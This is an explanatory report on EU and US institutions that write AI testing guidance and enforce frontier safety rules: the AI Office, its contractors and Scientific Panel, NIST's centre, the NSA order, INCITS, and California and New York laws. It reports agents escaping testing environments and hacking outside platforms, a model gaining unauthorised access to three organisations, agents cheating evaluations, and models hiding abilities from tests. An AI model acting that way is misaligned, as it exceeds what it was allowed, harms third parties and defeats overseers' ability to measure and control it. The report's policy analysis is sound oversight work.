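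Meta can't join the taskforce because it hasn't signed the code. Researchers, external evaluators and civil society groups can't join either, although the taskforce may ask outsiders for their views. The Office publishes a list of participants and, as BABL AI notes, "high-level summaries" of the meetings, subject to commercial confidentiality. That is better than the provider workshops during the drafting, whose minutes apparently never reached the other participants. But a summary like "participants discussed forecasts" wouldn't help a researcher who thinks the companies' forecasting methods are poor.

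### Forty people in the safety unit

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, gave these figures in a parliamentary reply, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A month later, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people. The counts may differ because of vacancies or because one includes support staff.

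Forty people is about three to eight for each of the 5 to 15 providers that the code's drafters expected. Those people have to read the frameworks and Model Reports, follow up incidents and keep up with the research. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the safety and compliance units had 71 people between them in August, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Even with the new posts, the two units would be well short of that, and the compliance unit also works on high-risk systems.

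Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". This should help them judge a test in which a model breaks into a replica network, but it is less useful for judging whether a model has noticed that it is being tested. Some of the staff do know that problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND. Brauner has co-written research on catching language models in lies.

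The Office can also run tests itself. In July 2025, it and two other members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran the cybersecurity tests in a joint exercise on AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The Commission also plans a separate EU evaluation capacity, covering cybersecurity, which it expects to be running in 2027.

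### Contractors who write tests and thresholds

The Office has hired outsiders for most of the specialist work. In 2025 it announced a €9.08 million tender in six lots, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots cover particular risks, and the sixth covers software and methods for testing AI agents. The table shows the contractors that have announced their role or that The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) found in procurement records.

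| Risk | Known contractors |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors |
| Loss of control | METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI |
| Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group and collaborators |

Several of these are the kind of organisation that JTC 21 seems to lack. FAR.AI is a non-profit that researches AI safety and tries to break models' safeguards, SecureBio assesses biological threats, and METR tests whether models could act dangerously on their own. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, says it had already helped the AI Office prepare the code.

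The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, asks the contractors on the five risks to do the following, though the scope varies by lot:

- hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and "corresponding thresholds"
- build new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission, and fit existing public tests into the same framework
- write a reference procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments
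- carry out complex evaluations on request, such as *uplift studies*, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous
- brief the Office regularly on new models, incidents and testing techniques

The thresholds could be the most important item, because the code has none to compare with a company's own. If *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) is right about the consortium's role, the consortium's experts will give the Office scenarios and thresholds over three years. These might put the danger level in the virus example at, say, 25% instead of the company's 40%. The 25% figure wouldn't bind the company, but the company would have to explain why its own was so much higher.

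Keeping the tools private stops developers from training their models on them, but it also stops other researchers from checking the tests. A badly designed test could therefore stay in use for a long time.

The pool of suitable contractors is small, and some have several roles. METR wrote sample frameworks that companies can use to comply with the code, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, and now helps the regulator assess the risk of loss of control. It would be hard to find a qualified contractor that had never dealt with an AI company, and one without such ties might know much less. The budget is also modest. The tender averages about €1.5 million per lot, which has to pay for staff, computing power and, in some cases, studies with human volunteers.

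### The Scientific Panel

The AI Act also created a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties in Article 55 began to apply. More than 1,000 people had applied for a place, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), where one of the members works.

The call for applications (European Commission, 2025) barred anyone employed by an AI provider or with a contract with one. Members must publish declarations of interest, which the experts who wrote the code apparently never had to do. The selection rules also allow no more than three nationals of any country and reserve at least 80% of the places for nationals of the EU and its close partners, such as Norway and Switzerland. The quota is based on nationality, not workplace, so Europeans who work in America count towards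 it. Mantas Mazeika, for instance, is a Lithuanian at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that announced his appointment (CAIS, 2026).

The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Three members, Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, helped write the code's safety chapter. They can explain what the drafters meant by a vague clause, but they may be inclined to defend it.

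The European Commission lists members' names and nationalities on its website and puts their biographies in a separate file. Going by the work they are best known for, at least 15 of the 60 specialise in alignment or in evaluating models:

| Main work | Members |
|---|---|
| Alignment and other technical safety research | Maksym Andriushchenko, Yoshua Bengio, Adam Gleave, Jacob Hilton, Marius Hobbhahn, Mantas Mazeika, Nandi Schoots |
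| Testing what models can do or how they behave | Alexandra Abbas, Sahar Abdelnabi, José Hernández-Orallo, Kamilė Lukošiūtė, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Daniel Paleka, Dan Saattrup Smart, Hjalmar Wijk |

Whom to count is debatable. Saattrup Smart, for example, is known for testing how well models handle European languages, which has little to do with danger. But adding people who work on computer security, formal verification or policy at testing organisations would bring the total above 20. Either way, the share is far higher than among the nine experts who led the work on the safety chapter. Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, so the panel has someone who could judge whether a company's deception test is any good.

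Some of these members also have ties to the contractors. Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, and Wijk has worked at METR. A panel member could therefore advise the Office on a method that his own organisation was paid to develop. The Act requires the Office to manage such conflicts, and the obvious solution is for the member to stay out of that discussion. The ban on contracts with AI providers applies to "the candidate" and doesn't obviously cover someone whose employer has tested models for OpenAI.

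The panel's strongest power is the *qualified alert*. Members can issue one if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or should be classed as having systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An alert must give reasons and the relevant facts, and it allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model or request measures. It can also lead the Commission to designate the model as having systemic risk, which would bring its provider under Article 55.

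artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert needs a simple majority, or 31 votes if all 60 members take part. With the support of a third of the members, 20 people, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, though the AI Office can refuse. So the 15 specialists couldn't do either on their own. They would have to persuade at least five colleagues that a question was worth asking, and 16 that a risk was worth an alert.

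The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members discussed their initial work on evaluations, the code's four compulsory risks and sociotechnical risks. They could also suggest topics to discuss with the Office. The Commission's report mentions no alert.

### The Advisory Forum

The Advisory Forum is broader and has less power. It has 174 members from companies, civil society and universities, whom the Commission chose from more than 700 applications. They serve two-year terms, renewable once. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which write Europe's standards, have permanent seats, so they also advise the Commission on standards. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats too. The Commission expects the forum to give opinions and recommendations when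 the Commission or the AI Board asks for them, but the forum can't issue alerts.

On 16 November 2026 the forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs. Catarina Santos Nunes, an executive at the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, is co-chair for the commercial members. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, co-chair for the other members, is deputy director of the European branch of CDT, the digital rights group that objected when the drafters made discrimination an optional risk. The forum lets her raise that objection again, but the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* describes discussions of AI companions and AI agents, not of the code's list of risks.

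### A legal study of who is responsible

The Commission has also published a detailed interpretation of one part of the code, Commitment 8, under which a company must decide who is responsible for its risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, asks how the commitment should be interpreted and what providers should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which lists four responsibilities:

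- overseeing how the company handles systemic risk
- "owning" the risks, which means managing them day to day
- supporting and monitoring that work
- giving assurance that it is adequate, for example through an internal audit

In a small company, one manager might try to do all of these and end up checking her own work. The study examines the measure's wording, the surrounding text, related law and the rule's purpose. It also compares the measure with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist.

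The EU's publications catalogue lists DG CONNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office, but no individual authors. The AI Act doesn't give the study legal effect, and the catalogue doesn't present it as official guidelines, so a company can ignore the checklist. But an official deciding whether a company's arrangements are adequate will probably start from it, and so will a cautious company lawyer.

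This approach works well for Commitment 8, because lawyers and risk managers have long experience of dividing up responsibilities. It would work less well for "state-of-the-art" deception tests, because only someone who follows the research can tell which tests are state of the art.

### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

Until August 2026 the AI Office could talk to companies about compliance but couldn't compel them to do anything. Since 2 August it has been able to use the Commission's powers under the Act:

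- Article 91: demand documents and information.
- Article 92: evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the Scientific Panel.
- Article 93: request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw a model.
- Article 101: fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

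The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Virkkunen didn't name the companies. Mätzler, a lawyer, treats the requests as evidence of what the Office expects from providers, so a request can change how companies read the code even if no penalty follows.

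In October it became public that the Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that summarises a Euronews report.

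The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on the incidents on 9 October and then contributed questions to the Office's requests. The Commission asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Alignment researchers on the panel have therefore had at least a chance to influence enforcement within months of their appointment.

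It isn't clear that the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether it applies to models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute its scope. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, and the code calls for providers to manage risks throughout that life. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, though the company may have done so as a precaution.

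The question about changes in safety practice probably has the strongest legal basis. Even if the Act did not cover the escape itself, a company that sells a similar model in Europe has to assess that model's risks and could hardly leave out what it learned from the escape.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other non-profits urged EU leaders to follow up the Commission's requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Two MEPs and several researchers supported the letter.

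### What a company outside the code must show

A company that hasn't signed the code must show in another way that it complies. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the code. Suppose Meta had a model with systemic risk and didn't use risk tiers. It could describe its own method for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, and explain why this protects people at least as well as risk tiers would.

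The law doesn't require tiers, and Meta could argue as much. But the officials who read Meta's analysis will have spent more than a year discussing tiers with its competitors, so they are likely to judge that analysis by the code anyway. Meta avoided committing itself to the code's wording by refusing to sign, but it also gave up its seat in the taskforce where the other companies discuss what that wording means.

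## Who writes testing guidance and standards in the United States?

No federal law in the United States requires companies to test their most capable models, so there is no equivalent of Article 55 of the EU AI Act for technical documents to spell out. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, publishes voluntary guidance. INCITS, a private standards committee, began recruiting people for a frontier AI standard in June 2026. That month, President Trump also assigned the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models are dangerously good at hacking, using a classified test.

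### A small centre with a new name

One centre at NIST does most of the agency's work on advanced models. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The EU's AI Office announced nearly as much as the centre's annual funding for a single tender for outside testers. The centre has also lost staff and had trouble keeping a director. One lost the job within days of starting in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, left after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman,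 became interim director, according to National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

The centre depends on voluntary agreements for access to models. It signed its first with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST. This is probably more hands-on experience than any European regulator has, but the centre can't make a company act on a bad result.

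The centre's remit covers dangerous capabilities more explicitly than misalignment. According to its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave room for loss of control, but "demonstrable" could make it harder to include, much as the EU's standardisation request makes it easy to leave out research that is still experimental. The centre has published a research post on one related problem, AI agents that cheat in evaluations, for example by finding the answers instead of working them out. Cheating distorts the score, which is reason enough for a measurement agency to study it, and it is also evidence that an agent will pursue a high score in ways its developers didn't intend.

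In June 2026, officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. In August, members of Congress started asking about the missing reports. The centre's page still features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, so the pause may have started after that or may not cover foreign models.

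In October the White House also planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Associated Press reported that critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, while other people think the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders would have a better chance of noticing interference if the centre published its results.

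At present, an administration can rename the centre or change its task without asking Congress. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### How NIST writes and revises a draft

NIST's procedure is much simpler than JTC 21's. Its staff write a draft, publish it and invite comments, usually for a month or two. They then decide what to change and publish a second draft or a final version. Anyone can comment without joining a committee or paying a fee. The researcher in Lyon who had to go through AFNOR could send NIST an email. But she would have no vote, and no committee member could hold up the text on her behalf.

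The main NIST document on dangerous capabilities is AI 800-1, which gives developers advice on managing the risk that people misuse their models. The first draft came out in July 2024. GovAI, the research centre on AI governance, asked for several changes:

- NIST should specify which models the guidance is for.
- Developers of the most capable models should have a safety framework.
- Developers shouldn't decide whether to release a model by comparing risk estimates with risk thresholds. NIST should also allow thresholds based on capabilities.

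The last request makes a large practical difference. With a risk threshold, the company in the virus example would have to estimate how likely an attack is and how many people it would kill. With a capability threshold, it would only have to measure how many novices produce a workable plan, which is far easier, although someone would still have to judge how much danger that number represents. The EU's code, whose drafters included a former deputy director of GovAI, also uses tiers based on capabilities.

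Industry commented too. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. Its *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800-1* (2024) asks mainly for consistency, both with the government's other AI guidance and across a model's life.

In January 2025, NIST published a second draft of its guidance on AI misuse, adding appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. The appendices made the advice more specific but didn't extend it to misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers, because the document covers only misuse. Comments closed that March, after the Trump administration had taken office.

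NIST has also worked on a broader standard for testing and evaluating all kinds of AI, and published an outline in 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) responds that testing advanced models is different. It points to companies' frontier safety frameworks, in which testers often start from a far more detailed account of how someone could cause harm. This is a fair point, since a test for help with biological weapons has little in common with an accuracy test for a hiring tool, but it is also convenient for the Forum's members, who write those frameworks themselves.

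In July 2026, NIST launched a platform that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Keeping the data private avoids one of the problems with printing a test in a standard.

### The NSA's secret threshold

On 2 June, Trump signed the executive order that led to the pause in reports, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order gives NIST only a consulting role, through the Commerce Secretary.

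The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. They might include banks or power grid operators, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers exploit them.

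Industry had already influenced these terms somewhat. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier version asked for 90 days, and that the administration dropped it after companies complained of overregulation.

The framework itself isn't public. The White House reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but wouldn't release it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump a month later, urging him to publish it (ARI, 2026). Cyber tests are kept secret for a good reason, since the questions could help attackers, but this doesn't explain why the framework has to be secret too. The EU's AI Office also keeps its contractors' tests private, but the code of practice is public.

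Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. Liu proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the checking. These centres have secure facilities and staff who know the field, and they don't need money from AI companies. However, they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency they were checking than of the companies.

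The NSA has extensive expertise in hacking and is a sensible choice for judging models' hacking skills. But the order asks only for tests of those skills, so it would not cover a model that is mediocre at hacking but has a strong tendency to deceive its developers.

### INCITS project 594202x

INCITS works under the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private body that accredits American standards developers. In June 2026, INCITS invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to work on project 594202x, a "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI".

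ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a framework for dangers to the public that may be unique to the most advanced general-purpose systems, and gives cyber and biological threats as its examples. The framework will cover the whole process of managing these risks, from identification to response. The announcement doesn't mention loss of control, deception or misalignment, but it doesn't exclude them either, and Rohit Israni, who chairs INCITS's AI committee, spoke of "increasingly autonomous" systems and emergent risks. Still, a participant who wanted a deception test in the standard would probably have to argue first that it belonged there, which nobody would have to do for a biological test.

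The announcement doesn't name the project's proposer or editor, but the Frontier Model Forum is clearly close to the work. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, is the only person quoted apart from Israni, and ANSI picked him to moderate a session on the project at its July conference in Denver. The speakers were to come from Microsoft (a Forum member), NIST and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. None of these three organizations is mainly an alignment research group, although all have people who work on AI risk.

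The project's title also resembles the Forum's language. In its comments to NIST in 2025, the Forum wrote that the "unique nature" of the risks from advanced AI had led to a new instrument, the frontier safety framework. The Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* describes its programme to refine these frameworks and establish best practice for them. The Forum's technical reports trace the idea to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks and METR published an introduction to them. The most likely starting point for the INCITS standard is therefore the frontier safety framework, which AI companies developed for their own use and have since compared with one another.

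Companies have used their existing frameworks on real models, and a committee that started from nothing could take years to reach the same point. But a standard based on current practice tends to leave out what companies don't yet do. If most of them have thresholds for biological risk and only vague language on deception, a consensus standard will probably be vague on deception too.

ANSI has a rule against dominance by one interest, which JTC 21's critics would probably like to see in Europe. ANSI generally considers a committee balanced if no interest category has a majority, or more than a third of the members when the standard concerns safety. How much the rule helps depends on how members are categorised. A consultant who advises AI companies could be in a different category from her clients, as in the disputed surveys of JTC 21. INCITS charges organisations for membership, so a university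 group has to pay to take part, while commenting on a NIST draft is free.

In June the committee was still looking for participants, and a consensus standard usually takes a year or more to write. Even the finished standard won't carry anything like the European presumption of conformity.

### How voluntary guidance gains force

A company can ignore a NIST document unless someone else requires it to comply. The most direct way to do that is through government purchasing. For example, the Defense Department wrote NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive but unclassified information into its contracts, so contractors that handle such information now have to follow it. The department could do the same with a guide to testing AI models, and a developer that wanted the contract would have to comply.

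A private buyer, such as a bank that licenses a model, could also require the developer to follow the INCITS framework once it exists. If the developer skipped a required test, the bank could sue for breach of contract. Whether the standard uses "shall" or "should" would matter here as much as it does in Europe.

State legislatures can also refer to outside documents. Texas, for instance, gives a company a defence if it discovers a violation of the state's AI law through its own review and otherwise substantially follows NIST's risk management guidance for generative AI or a similar framework. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they incorporate national and international standards into it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the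 country and abroad. Marta Ziosi also helped lead the group that drafted the EU code's rules on risk assessment.

Finally, voluntary guidance can influence negligence lawsuits, in which courts ask whether the defendant took reasonable care. Suppose a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. The hospital's lawyers could point out that NIST recommends testing whether a model can help with such attacks, and that the developer didn't do it. The developer wouldn't automatically lose, since the guidance is only evidence of what a careful company would do. The hospital would also have to prove that the failure to test contributed to the harm.

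Following industry practice doesn't guarantee that a company will win in court, either. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about two tugboats that lost their coal barges in a storm in 1928. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners at the time didn't supply them, but a federal appeals court still held the owner responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could reason the same way if deception tests were cheap and effective and the INCITS standard had left them out. At the moment, though, it would be hard to persuade a judge that these tests are as reliable as a radio.

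The NSA's framework could gain force less formally. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" and stresses how much institutional machinery it creates. An AI company that hopes to sell to the government may not want to be the one that refused early access. But the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release, so the agencies couldn't rely on that section to punish a refusal.

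### Auditors by the end of the year

In September 2026, after several AI systems had escaped their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta had earlier refused the European text.

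A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, follows up the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. When it started work in October, it told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In early December it agreed on dates with the six companies, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

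- By 31 December, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may have little to audit against at first, because they could start a month before the companies' standards are due. Financial auditors check a company's books against accounting rules that somebody else wrote, but here the companies will write the standards themselves unless they borrow from NIST or, eventually, INCITS. An auditor could then confirm that a company had followed its own standards without being able to judge whether those standards were good.

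### Bills that would make testing compulsory

In September OpenAI called on Congress to require testing protocols, independent assessment and evaluations before release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same month, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a "growing chorus" of policymakers, industry leaders and advocates calling for independent assessments.

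Three detailed proposals existed by early December, and none would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations, and would give the government power to block dangerous models. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Who would test | What a model would have to meet |
|---|---|---|
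| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Conditions for a licence, needed before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Obernolte introduced the original version in July, and it already included independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He isn't formally a sponsor of the revised version, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one with support from both parties.

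The SAFE AI Act would also go furthest on misalignment. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. NIST's centre could require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Both requirements would be difficult to write because there is no agreed measure of human oversight or capability growth. The centre has $10 million a year and no permanent director, so it would have to hire many people before it could write them.

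It might have time to do so. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act that spring, companies wouldn't have to meet most of its requirements until late 2028.

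## When do companies' own safety frameworks bind them?

California law binds the largest AI developers to testing rules they write themselves. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required each of them to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from 1 January 2027.

### How a framework works

A safety framework lists the safeguards a company promises to apply if a model reaches certain danger thresholds. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. They found that the five frameworks share a broad structure but differ in terminology and implementation.

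The choice of which risks to cover shapes the rest of a framework. OpenAI includes a risk in its framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Requiring risks to be measurable makes sense in a document built around tests, but it counts against including misalignment, which is hard to measure.

Anthropic and Microsoft test models in two stages. They first look for early signs of a dangerous capability and run a full evaluation only if they find them. This saves a lot of work on harmless models, but a model that hid its abilities in the first stage might never get a full evaluation.

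The companies then use the results to decide what to do. Meta's framework links its thresholds to three options: stopping development, withholding the model, or releasing it. Anthropic's links each level to a set of safeguards, a system loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether certain safeguards are sufficient, and share their plans with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors. A board committee oversees OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, and Google has an AGI Safety Council. None of these companies needs outside approval to amend its framework.

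### The same danger in three wordings

The table shows how three companies worded their thresholds in their 2025 frameworks. They revise these documents often, so the current wording may differ.

| Company | Biological and similar weapons | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | No threshold; the framework lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards as subjects for research |
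| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them | No separate threshold; a model that can do an entry-level Anthropic researcher's job triggers a duty to explain how the company has mitigated misalignment risks |
| Google DeepMind | The model can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor", which substantially increases the actor's ability to cause mass casualties | The model has enough situational awareness and stealth that Google "cannot rule out" its undermining human control, unless Google adds safeguards |

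For weapons, all three describe a fairly unskilled or poorly equipped attacker. But "meaningful", "significantly" and "substantially" don't specify how much help counts. In the earlier virus example, the model raised novices' success rate from 10% to 34%, and a company could argue either way about whether that crossed any of these thresholds.

The companies differ much more on misalignment. Only Google had a threshold for it, and that threshold depends on whether a model is able to deceive its developers, however often it tries.

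### What the two laws require

Both laws put their main duties on *large frontier developers*. These are companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore includes loss of control, which NIST's guidance on misuse leaves out.

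The table compares the main clauses in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final version of the RAISE Act.

| Subject | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish it, carry it out and comply with it; describe how the company "approaches" ten topics | The same duties and topics, described "in detail" |
| Release of a new model | Publish summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The same |
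| Models used inside the company | Send the state a confidential summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment, normally every three months | The same |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Changes to the framework | Publish material changes and a justification within 30 days | The same |
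| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for it | The state's Attorney General | The state's Attorney General |

The ten topics include thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. Neither law sets a minimum standard for any of them. A company must describe how it defines its threshold for biological weapons, for example, but it can set that threshold wherever it likes.

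*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, describes the two framework clauses as using the same language. But New York's clause includes the words "in detail," and publishing a document that doesn't comply with the law is itself a violation. The state could therefore cite those words to argue that a framework covering outside testing in one vague sentence violates the law.

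Both laws also require a company to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This requirement is much weaker than the European presumption of conformity. A company doesn't have to adopt any particular standard, and following one doesn't show that it has met the law. If INCITS finishes its frontier AI standard, a company could presumably reject it and explain why.

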